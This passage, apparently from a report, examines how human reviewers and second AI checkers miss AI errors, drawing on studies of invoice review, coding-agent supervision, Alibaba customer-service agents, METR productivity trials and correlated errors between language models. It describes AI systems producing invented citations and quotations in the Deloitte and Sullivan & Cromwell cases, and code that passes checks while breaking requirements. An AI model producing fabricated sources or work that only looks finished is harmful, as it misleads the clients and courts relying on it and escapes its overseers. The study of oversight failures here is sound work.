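Suppose an AI enters the amounts from suppliers' invoices, and a clerk approves 2,000 invoices a day. If the AI gets 0.5% of them wrong, ten of those invoices will have errors in the entered amounts. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 14.4 seconds for each invoice.

| Share of errors she catches | 2,000 invoices: caught / missed | 4,000 invoices: caught / missed |
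|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 / 1 | 18 / 2 |
| 70% | 7 / 3 | 14 / 6 |
| 50% | 5 / 5 | 10 / 10 |
| 30% | 3 / 7 | 6 / 14 |

If her detection rate stays the same, doubling the volume doubles the number of errors she misses. But her working day is the same length, so she now has 7.2 seconds per invoice. If this lowers her detection rate from 70% to 50%, she misses ten errors a day instead of three. She also catches ten instead of seven, so a manager who counts only the errors she reports will think she has improved.

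She could instead check 2,000 of the 4,000 invoices properly and approve the rest unread. She would then catch about 7 of the 20 errors, so skimming all the invoices is better if it catches more than 35% of the errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors by looking up a single line of a financial statement, twice as many as a random lookup would have caught. A tired clerk may not skim as well.

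At €25 an hour, the 14.4 seconds the clerk spends on each invoice cost 10 cents. At the original volume she finds one error in about every 286 invoices, so her checks pay for themselves if a missed error would cost more than about €29. Slower checks need a much higher error rate to be worthwhile. *Counting the Bandages* assumes that each lookup takes three minutes and each missed error wastes ten hours. Under those assumptions, checking every line is worthwhile only if the error rate exceeds 4.5%.

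Two AI systems with nearly equal accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. On 4,000 items, that is a difference of 384 reviews. The system that needed less review may have given better warning of which outputs were doubtful.

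Many firms depend on this kind of checking. The same paper cites a study of 86 AI systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. But a McKinsey survey cited in Accounting Today's *Errors in Deloitte report underscore need for care with AI* suggests that much AI output goes unchecked. Only 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said employees reviewed all of its output before using it, and a similar share said employees checked 20% or less.

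### Why people overlook what they seldom see

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 57 students, working without AI, sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. The students knew what proportion of each set was cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As cancerous cells became more common, students missed a smaller share of them but mistook more healthy cells for cancerous ones.

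Part of this shift is sensible. Suppose a blurry cell's appearance gives no clue whether it is cancerous or healthy. If only 10% of cells are cancerous, this one has a 10% chance of being cancerous. Calling it healthy is then the better guess, unless missing a cancerous cell is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. In fraud detection, a miss is often that much worse than a false alarm, so a reviewer who aims to be right as often as possible will miss too much fraud.

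More reviewers do not necessarily help. When Epping and colleagues combined several students' answers by majority vote, the groups missed more of the rare cells than individuals did. If each reviewer independently catches a share *p* of the errors, a majority of three catches

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three reviewers work independently and decide by majority vote, they catch 78% of incorrect invoices when each reviewer catches 70%, but only 22% when each catches 30%. A firm can avoid this problem by holding an invoice whenever any one reviewer objects. Three reviewers who each catch 30% would then catch 66% between them, though fewer if they tend to overlook the same errors. They would also hold up more correct invoices.

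People also miss rare things that they would recognise at once, so doubtful cases cannot be the whole explanation. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched screens of 12 letters for a T among Ls, and only one screen in ten contained a T. When the researchers added screens on which Ts were common, the students found more of the Ts on the original screens. They also searched for longer before answering that there was no T, 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8.

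This suggests that people stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. But when Becker and colleagues tracked eye movements in a later experiment, the extra screens made people look more at letters that resembled the target, without making them inspect more letters overall. In an earlier study that the paper cites, people had to wait before answering and still missed more of the rare targets. Giving the clerk more time might therefore help less than the arithmetic implies.

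According to Becker and colleagues, trained radiologists and airport security staff also show the effect, so student boredom alone does not explain it. However, none of these experiments shows the clerk's actual detection rate. The errors she is looking for are twenty times rarer than the cancerous cells, which should make them harder to catch, but she can check an invoice against the purchase order.

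### When the work looks finished

Supervisors also miss quite common errors when nothing draws attention to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to supervise a coding agent on six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but broke one of the written requirements in the other two. Participants had read that the check covered only basic functions.

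The programmers fixed the hidden defects in 10 of 36 tasks in the first half of the experiment. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second half. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so they would have had little reason to ask a colleague for help. More skilled programmers caught more defects, but programmers with more experience of AI agents did not.

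Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into making the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged supervision by keyboard activity might therefore reward less effective supervisors.

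A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the overall detection rate was about the same before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

These participants had to find a fault in one piece of work. Supervisors may also have to notice that a whole system has begun to fail, and the best recent test of this comes from medicine. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Most were doctors and 18 were final-year medical students. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right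 on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked whether anything had changed. Yet they must have overruled the AI more often than not, since they got 58% right when it was always wrong. People can apparently keep correcting an AI's answers without concluding that the system has broken down.

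Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. These first answers did not get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, but participants became less confident in them. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves instead of the AI. The AI deteriorated unusually fast. A slower decline would give supervisors more examples to learn from, but also more time to get used to it.

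### Supervising the AI agent at Alibaba

Unlike an invoice waiting for a clerk, a customer service chat can get worse with delay, because the customer may get angrier with every useless reply. The August 2024 experiment on Taobao tested human supervision of an AI agent in live conversations. Its 647 customer service workers were remote gig workers who handled about three chats at once. Alibaba paid them per chat, with a bonus for quality on the chats that the AI could not handle.

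For the first two weeks of August, all 647 worked without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, a randomly chosen 302 supervised it on standardised chats and handled the rest themselves, while the other 345 continued to handle all their chats themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how the two groups' results changed. Only 5.8% of the 680,676 chats were standardised.

On those chats, the agent cut the average length by about 16% but lowered ratings by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within a week did not change significantly in the daily data but rose by 2.5 percentage points in the hourly data. On all other chats, the workers who had the agent were about 2% faster and received ratings 0.091 points higher. They switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the agent had taken over some of their work. Across all chats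 combined, ratings did not change significantly, since the small gain applied to 94% of the work.

If a worker had not already stepped in, two monitoring programs could hand the chat over to one. The first did so when the customer's request went beyond what the agent could do, and the second when the customer's wording showed frustration or doubt. To judge how well these interventions worked, Wang and colleagues matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

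| What happened to the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished it alone | 35.0% | −48% | No significant change | −0.858 |
| Software detected a request beyond the agent | 44.1% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |

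(The paper gives the changes in length as 64.6%, 19.1%, 40.8% and 9.5%, but these are differences in logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.)

Workers rescued the technical failures almost completely, though this took some extra time. They were much less successful with frustrated customers, but there were few of these, so they account for only a modest part of the overall fall in ratings. Multiplying each group's share by its change in rating gives a total fall of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main analysis. About two thirds of that fall comes from chats that the agent finished alone. No alert went off in those chats, and customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, but they still rated the service lower. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's way of communicating. If they are right, better alerts would not recover most of the lost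 ratings.

### Why angry customers were harder to rescue

In technical cases, where a request goes beyond what the agent can do, the worker takes over an unsolved problem and a customer who is still fairly patient. When the software detected frustration, the customer had usually been getting nowhere for a while. The paper's averages imply that these frustrated customers had exchanged roughly seven rounds of messages with the agent before a worker took over, compared with about three in the technical cases. A correct answer might have satisfied them at the third message, but by the eighth they also wanted someone to make up for the time they had lost.

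Workers also seem to have tried less hard with frustrated customers. After taking over these chats from an agent, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 in the technical cases, and replied about a second more slowly. According to a language model's grading of the chats, they also asked fewer questions and offered fewer solutions, but showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after repeatedly finding that effort makes no difference. Workers may have decided that trying harder wouldn't help and saved their energy for other customers.

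The experiment did not test that explanation, and the difference in effort is fairly small. An angry customer may also leave before the worker can say much. Workers' pay for a standardised chat did not depend on its quality, so they had little reason to persist, but this was equally true of the technical cases, in which they made more effort.

Workers who stepped in before any alert made about as much effort as in the technical cases, and ratings fell by less than when the software had to detect the frustration. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that early intervention matters. They are probably right, but workers chose which chats to take over and may have chosen ones they could save. Waiting for an alert is easy when a worker has two other customers to answer, but a worker who waits will make an omission error whenever the software fails to raise one.

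The comparison also makes the late rescues look worse than they were. The researchers matched chats on factors including topic, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's earlier record. But they selected the agent's chats in this group because the customer later became frustrated, while the matched customers may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy with a person. Ratings are also missing for 83% of all chats, and customers who leave ratings may not be typical.

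### Reviews that let AI errors through

In 2025, Deloitte refunded Australia's employment department more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to the trade publication CFO Dive. Its report for the department cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune. An unnamed source quoted in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) said that the firm's internal investigation linked the problems to human error. That does not explain who checked the report before publication, or how. AB magazine, an accountancy journal, infers from the published errors that consultancies almost certainly review such reports, but only vaguely.

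More is known about the review in a case from April 2026, because the firm had to explain itself to a judge. The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* reports that opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found errors in it. In a letter dated 18 April, the partner Andrew Dietderich admitted that some of the errors were AI hallucinations, meaning invented or misquoted sources. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) reports that the firm submitted roughly 40 corrections to the motion and related documents. The errors included wrong page numbers and quotations that did not appear in the cases cited.

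Dietderich wrote that lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and that the firm instructed them in its manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy. The firm's separate procedure for reviewing citations also failed to catch the AI's errors, as well as others that seemed to be at least partly human. This is the firm's own account, but it seems credible because it is embarrassing and the firm would be unwise to mislead a judge.

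The letter does not name the AI tool, and the reason the review failed can only be inferred. Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, suspects that lawyers check AI-generated text less carefully when it already looks finished. This is plausible given the programmers who passed defective code with high confidence, and an emergency motion also leaves little time for checking. AB magazine offers another explanation, that firms designed their reviews to catch human mistakes, such as wrong calculations, rather than the kind AI makes. This can explain only part of the failure here, since the reviewers also missed human mistakes.

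## What performance figures and self-assessments fail to show

Anyone who looked up the cases in Sullivan & Cromwell's motion could have found the false quotations, as the opposing lawyers did. Other problems don't show up where a firm looks for them. AccComp's managers, for example, saw correct tax reports for years while their accountants forgot how to prepare them.

### Better averages, worse top performers

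From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba tested an AI assistant for workers who answer Taobao customers' questions about returns, refunds and repairs. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, which the worker could send with one click, edit or ignore. In Alibaba's later experiment, workers instead supervised an AI agent that ran the chat itself.

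Alibaba measured the quality of its service chats by customers' ratings from 1 to 5 and by how often customers came back about the same issue within three days. Workers with the assistant identified the problem 7.9% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points from an average of 3.46. Repeat contacts did not change, and 38% of chats still led to one. Ni and colleagues point out that the assistant helped workers understand and answer customers but gave them no extra authority to solve the problem. A manager who looked at only one of the two quality measures would have missed either the higher ratings or the unchanged rate of repeat contacts.

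These effects are small partly because workers used the suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats. The effects are also averages over very different workers. The researchers sorted workers into five equal groups by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment.

| Earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Length of chat | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | −5.7% | +0.81 | No significant change |
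| Second fifth | −10.4% | No significant change | +0.19 | No significant change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | −2.3% | +0.08 | No significant change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | No significant change | −0.28 | +0.9 percentage points |

The top performers got worse on both measures of quality, which no one could have inferred from the averages. They still received higher ratings than the lowest fifth, so a manager comparing workers might also have missed the decline.

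The two largest rating effects are probably exaggerated because the comparison did not fully allow for luck. In the lowest fifth, the ratings of workers with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect. But each worker received only about 33 ratings a month, so some of them had just had a bad month and would have improved anyway. Some workers in the highest fifth had likewise been lucky and would have fallen back. However, the results were similar when Ni and colleagues sorted workers by other measures, such as speed. The rise in repeat contacts is also less likely to be distorted by luck, because workers were grouped by their ratings rather than their repeat contacts.

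Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way the top performers worked. Workers handled about 2.7 chats at once, and the researchers could see from the order of their messages when they left one customer for another. For the top fifth, using the assistant increased the time away from a chat by an estimated 27%, although this figure is only borderline significant. The increase came in the later stages of the chat, after the assistant had done its part. In those same stages, the workers took 17 to 19% longer to reply. The extra repeat contacts also came mostly within ten minutes of the end of the chat, as one would expect if customers had left with something unanswered. (All of these estimates compare using the assistant in every chat with never using it. The top fifth used it in 18% of chats, so the changes in practice were about a fifth as large.)

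The researchers also looked for evidence of four other explanations:

- **Worse suggestions.** The AI's diagnosis matched the category that the worker finally recorded about as often for the top fifth as for the lowest.
- **Too much reliance on the AI.** The top fifth used it less than half as often as the lowest fifth, and both groups were slightly more likely to use a suggestion when its diagnosis matched.
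- **Time spent deciding.** The top fifth took 6.4 seconds to decide whether to use a suggestion, compared with 7.7 seconds for the lowest fifth.
- **A heavier workload.** Top performers with the assistant had no more chats than those without it.

This makes disruption the best available explanation, but Ni and colleagues call their evidence consistent with it rather than proof. It is also unclear why the assistant would draw the best workers away from their customers when most other workers spent less time away. These were the best workers in a group that averaged about four months' experience, so the experiment provides little evidence about veterans.

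### Outcomes that nobody observes

Alibaba could count the customers who came back, but a firm can't record outcomes that depend on a decision it didn't make.

Lost sales, such as those after the sunscreen sold out on a Thursday, are one example, and over time they can make an AI's orders shrink. Suppose a shop's daily demand for a ready-made salad is 40, 60 or 80, each equally likely, and the shop throws away any unsold salads at the end of the day. An AI starts by ordering 60 a day, the true average demand. Each month after that, it sets the daily order to the average number sold per day in the previous month.

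| Month | Daily order | Average recorded sales | Average thrown away | Average lost sales, unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 53 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 53 | 49 | 4 | 11 |
| 3 | 49 | 46 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 46 | 44 | 2 | 16 |

Each month's lost sales lower the next month's order. The manager sees waste fall and orders match sales more and more closely, so she might conclude that demand is falling and the AI has tracked it well. Better software would treat sales on a sold-out day as the minimum demand, but would still have to estimate how many customers left with nothing.

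The same gap in the records affects how a firm judges overrides. If the AI recommends 60 salads and a planner orders 80, the shop finds out how many of the extra 20 it can sell. If the AI recommends 80 and she orders 60, and all 60 sell, nobody knows whether the other 20 would have sold too. A firm that compares orders with recorded sales will count her cut as a perfect forecast, so it will tend to overrate planners who cut orders.

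A firm's personnel files show only how the people it hired turned out, so they cannot show whether a recruiter was right overall to overrule an AI. Suppose the two disagree about 20 applicants. The recruiter hires ten whom the AI would have rejected, and seven of them do well. She rejects the ten whom the AI would have hired. If only two of those would have done well, she was right about 15 of the 20, and her overrides were valuable. If nine would have done well, she was right about only 8, and the firm should have followed the AI.

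### Why a person may never learn whether the machine is better

Even with experience, the recruiter may not learn whether to trust the AI. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows this with a mathematical model of a person who makes a series of high-stakes decisions with a machine's advice. Because so much depends on each decision, she does what seems best in that case and never experiments just to test the machine. She also learns whether the advice was right only if she acts, a limitation the paper calls verification bias.

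An insurance clerk who decides which claims to investigate for fraud never learns whether the claims she pays without investigating were honest. Suppose an AI flags ten claims that look fine to her. She investigates one to be safe, and it turns out to be honest. She trusts the flags a little less, so she pays the other nine. Five of them may be fraudulent, but she will never see the evidence that would have restored her trust.

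She does investigate claims that she finds suspicious, including some that the AI rates as honest. Those investigations show whether the AI misses frauds that she can spot, but not whether it spots frauds that she would miss, which is the main reason to have it. She may therefore regularly overrule the AI for years without ever rejecting it completely or learning which of them is better.

A clerk who weighs all her evidence correctly can still underrate a good machine, because her own decisions affect which evidence she never sees. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, the model implies that lasting uncertainty suggests a better machine and persistent overriding a worse one. A manager would find it hard to tell the two apart, because a clerk who is still unsure also overrides the machine often.

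The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many people are in this position. It is also weaker when people learn the outcome whatever they decide. For example, a planner who replaces the AI's sales forecast can later compare both forecasts with actual sales, as long as the product doesn't run out.

### How much faster people think AI makes them

A firm that lacks records can ask its staff whether the AI helps, but a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, suggests their answers can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 programmers did 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI.

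The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts' predictions were no more accurate, with economists predicting a reduction of 39% and machine-learning specialists one of 38%.

The programmers themselves reported the task times that revealed the slowdown, yet they still believed AI had sped them up. This is understandable because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who spends 119 minutes on a task with AI doesn't see that it would have taken 100 minutes without it, just as a firm doesn't see how a rejected applicant would have performed.

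The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the programmers studied were an unusual group. They knew their large projects extremely well, and fewer than half had used the main AI tool before. Becker, Rush and colleagues note that AI may still save time in other settings, and that later models might do so even in this one.

Later models probably do save programmers time. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new participants needed 4% less. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown, but METR thinks the true savings are larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided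 submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 90% on the other four. The overall saving is 42%, but if he withholds those four tasks from the trial, it will find a saving of only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR therefore regards the results as very weak evidence of how much time AI saves. A firm that wants to test for deskilling may face similar refusals, because it would also have to ask its staff to work without AI.

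METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving all participants the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight. This pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

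AI now probably saves many programmers time, but they may still misjudge how much. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that adds little to a project.

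Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of tenfold or more. It could examine published work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That trial is the only study METR knows of that compared people's impressions with their own measured times on the same tasks, so nobody can say how far off today's estimates are.

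People may also misjudge how well they can check an AI's answers, though the evidence for this is weak. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in about six months. In the last round, 23 people attempted four mathematical problems. Only 48% solved the hardest one, while confidence in the answers was about 35 percentage points higher. Participants were more confident that an answer was right than that they could prove it. But the study had no comparison group, and it measured how confident people felt about checking, not how well they checked.

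### When two AIs make the same mistake

A firm that doubts its staff's ability to check might have a second AI check the first. This works only if the two make different mistakes, since nothing draws attention to an error that both accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If one AI accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the other a share *p*₂, both accept

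*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent and only the first term remains.

Suppose two AIs check 1,000 incorrect invoices. One wrongly accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. The more accurate AI misses 50, and the firm hopes the other will catch those.

| Correlation between errors | Incorrect invoices that both accept | Of the better AI's 50 misses, caught by the other |
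|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 | 0 |

A firm that assumed the two AIs made errors independently would expect to miss 5 invoices and might miss 50. The AIs also disagree less as the check gets worse, on 140 of the incorrect invoices in the first row and 50 in the last. A manager who took agreement as a sign of quality would therefore have the most confidence in the check when the second AI was useless.

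Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even from different companies, so the overlap may grow as models improve.

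Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. They underrated models that were more accurate, sometimes marking those models' correct answers as wrong. A firm that uses one AI to measure another's error rate can therefore miss errors and get an error rate that is too low.

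Buying the second AI from a different company may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with public weights on true and false claims, and both models in a pair labeled about 13% of the false claims as true. The researchers then tried to read each model's judgment from its internal activity instead of its written answer. This reduced false agreement to about 9%, but only because the readings were more accurate; the errors were at least as correlated as before. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, false agreement rose slightly. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the second AI's accuracy probably matters more to a firm than who made it.

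Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time and could outvote the ones that were right. The weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. A firm also can't count on models to sound unsure when they share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were confident in their shared wrong answers, but this finding rests on only 12 questions.

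A firm can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their example, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs. In 6 of those, they also accept the true claim, which exposes the error. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so their answers look just like correct ones. The test can therefore reveal a smaller share of errors in a more consistent model.

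Most of these measurements come from exam-style questions, where the models can use only what they have learned. A second AI that compares an invoice with the purchase order has information that the first may have lacked, so their errors could overlap much less.

Shared errors can also affect people outside the firm. Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate real CVs and simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and firms that recruit well should all reject them. But if the models share a mistake about an applicant, all 20 firms may turn her down, and each will have a record only of its own rejection.

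## Which remedies have been tested

A firm can try to prevent these harms by changing how its staff practise, what they see before they decide, which cases reach them or how it checks the results. Researchers have tested some of these changes in working firms and others only in laboratories. In two of the field experiments, a change meant to help people use AI seems to have made their work worse.

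### Regular work without the AI

Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that plant operators could run the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Pilots train regularly in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when conditions allowed, because errors in manual flying had increased. But practice protects only the skills that people practise. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots could still fly by hand fairly well but had become worse at diagnosing failures. Similarly, a planner who types in her own orders once a week but copies the AI's forecasts gets no practice at forecasting.

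Two hospital studies provide some evidence on scheduled work without AI, though neither was designed to test it. In the Polish study, doctors' unassisted detection fell even though they still worked without AI on some days. It did not fall at the Japanese centre, where half of the rooms had no AI. Neither study included doctors who used AI all the time, so neither can show how much skill the unassisted work preserved. The Polish result does suggest that some AI-free days may not be enough to maintain skill.

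It is unclear whether any firm has measured the effects of a comparable rule. AccComp's retraining improved its accountants' skills, but the firm introduced several changes at once and did not test anyone's skill before or after.

The cost depends on whether the practice affects real decisions. Suppose the planner gets 70% of orders right and the AI 85%, and each wrong order costs €200. If she places 100 orders a week without the AI, about 15 more of them will be wrong, which costs the firm €3,000. If she instead writes down her own forecasts for those products and the firm uses the AI's orders, the practice costs about €83, at two minutes per forecast and €25 an hour. She can still compare her forecasts with sales later, unless the products sell out. But she may try less hard when nothing depends on her answer.

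### An attempt before the AI's answer

A firm can also make people commit to an answer before the AI shows them its own. This should give them practice and make it harder to accept the AI's answer without thinking. There is some evidence that it helps people learn, but it is weak. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people who worked longer before asking for help improved slightly more, but they had chosen how long to wait.

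Having people answer before they see the AI's answer does not reliably protect them from a bad AI. Glickman and Sharot's participants judged each group of faces before they saw the biased AI's answer, and these first judgments still drifted towards the AI's bias. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, people who had to answer first lost confidence in their own answers as the AI got worse.

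The design also lets the firm store the planner's first forecast, the AI's forecast and her final order. By comparing all three with what sold, the firm can see whether her own forecasts are getting worse and whether her overrides help. But her first forecasts are only a rough measure of her unassisted performance, because she knows that the AI's answer is coming. The extra step also takes time on every case, so a clerk with 14 seconds per invoice could do it only for a small sample.

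### A compulsory way of using AI

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested a stricter routine on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. In a morning session, pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business, and could work however they liked. In the afternoon, other pairs had to discuss the plan on a call and have Copilot write the first draft from the transcript.

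Only 71 of the 97 afternoon pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the morning. The afternoon documents averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning ones. A language model graded the documents and favoured long ones, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3.

Much of the trouble was practical. Of the 165 afternoon participants who described what they had done, 77 never managed to meet their partner, and only 37 used Copilot together as instructed. Yet the pairs who followed the routine also scored well below the morning pairs. Farach and colleagues calculate that ordinary afternoon tiredness has too small an effect to explain the result, but they cannot rule out other differences between the sessions, such as an overloaded network.

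The afternoon group was also taught to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback over several exchanges. The morning group learned about its features. Everyone then wrote a document alone. The afternoon group scored 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. About two thirds of the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement. Full marks were more common after the partnership training (77% compared with 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the scores, and more than half of the afternoon group had handed in nothing.

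All the researchers work for Microsoft. Their experiment is a reason to pilot a compulsory routine before imposing it, but it provides little evidence about overreliance because it measured document quality, not whether people caught the AI's mistakes.

### Disagreeing with an algorithm that contradicts itself

*The Power of Disagreement*, a loan experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, came closer to testing when people should override an algorithm. Evaluators decided on loan applications with an algorithm's recommendation. They had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. In all four combinations, evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

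Lu explained the result in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected it. They did this best when its reasons seemed inconsistent, as when an algorithm rates an applicant as risky but highlights a steady income and years of prompt repayment.

Evaluators who saw the reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they did not disagree much more often. Their overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing the number of borrowers who defaulted. Disagreeing too often made decisions worse, as expected with an accurate algorithm. If the algorithm is right about 90 of 100 applicants, an evaluator who overrides ten decisions at random will on average correct one mistake and make nine new ones.

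The study varied what evaluators could see, not how much they were encouraged to question the AI. ASU News nevertheless introduces it as evidence that loan officers do better when a lender encourages such questioning. Lu says that general scepticism was not what helped, and a manager who only told staff to challenge the algorithm more could get the excessive disagreement that made decisions worse.

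Evaluators may need plenty of information to make use of an algorithm's explanations. In a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found that decisions improved significantly, and gender bias fell, when evaluators had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This approach takes more of the evaluators' time, and it depends on explanations that show how the algorithm actually reached its result. If a language model wrote a smooth justification for whatever it recommended, it would remove the inconsistencies that helped these evaluators.

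### Salespeople with different ways of working

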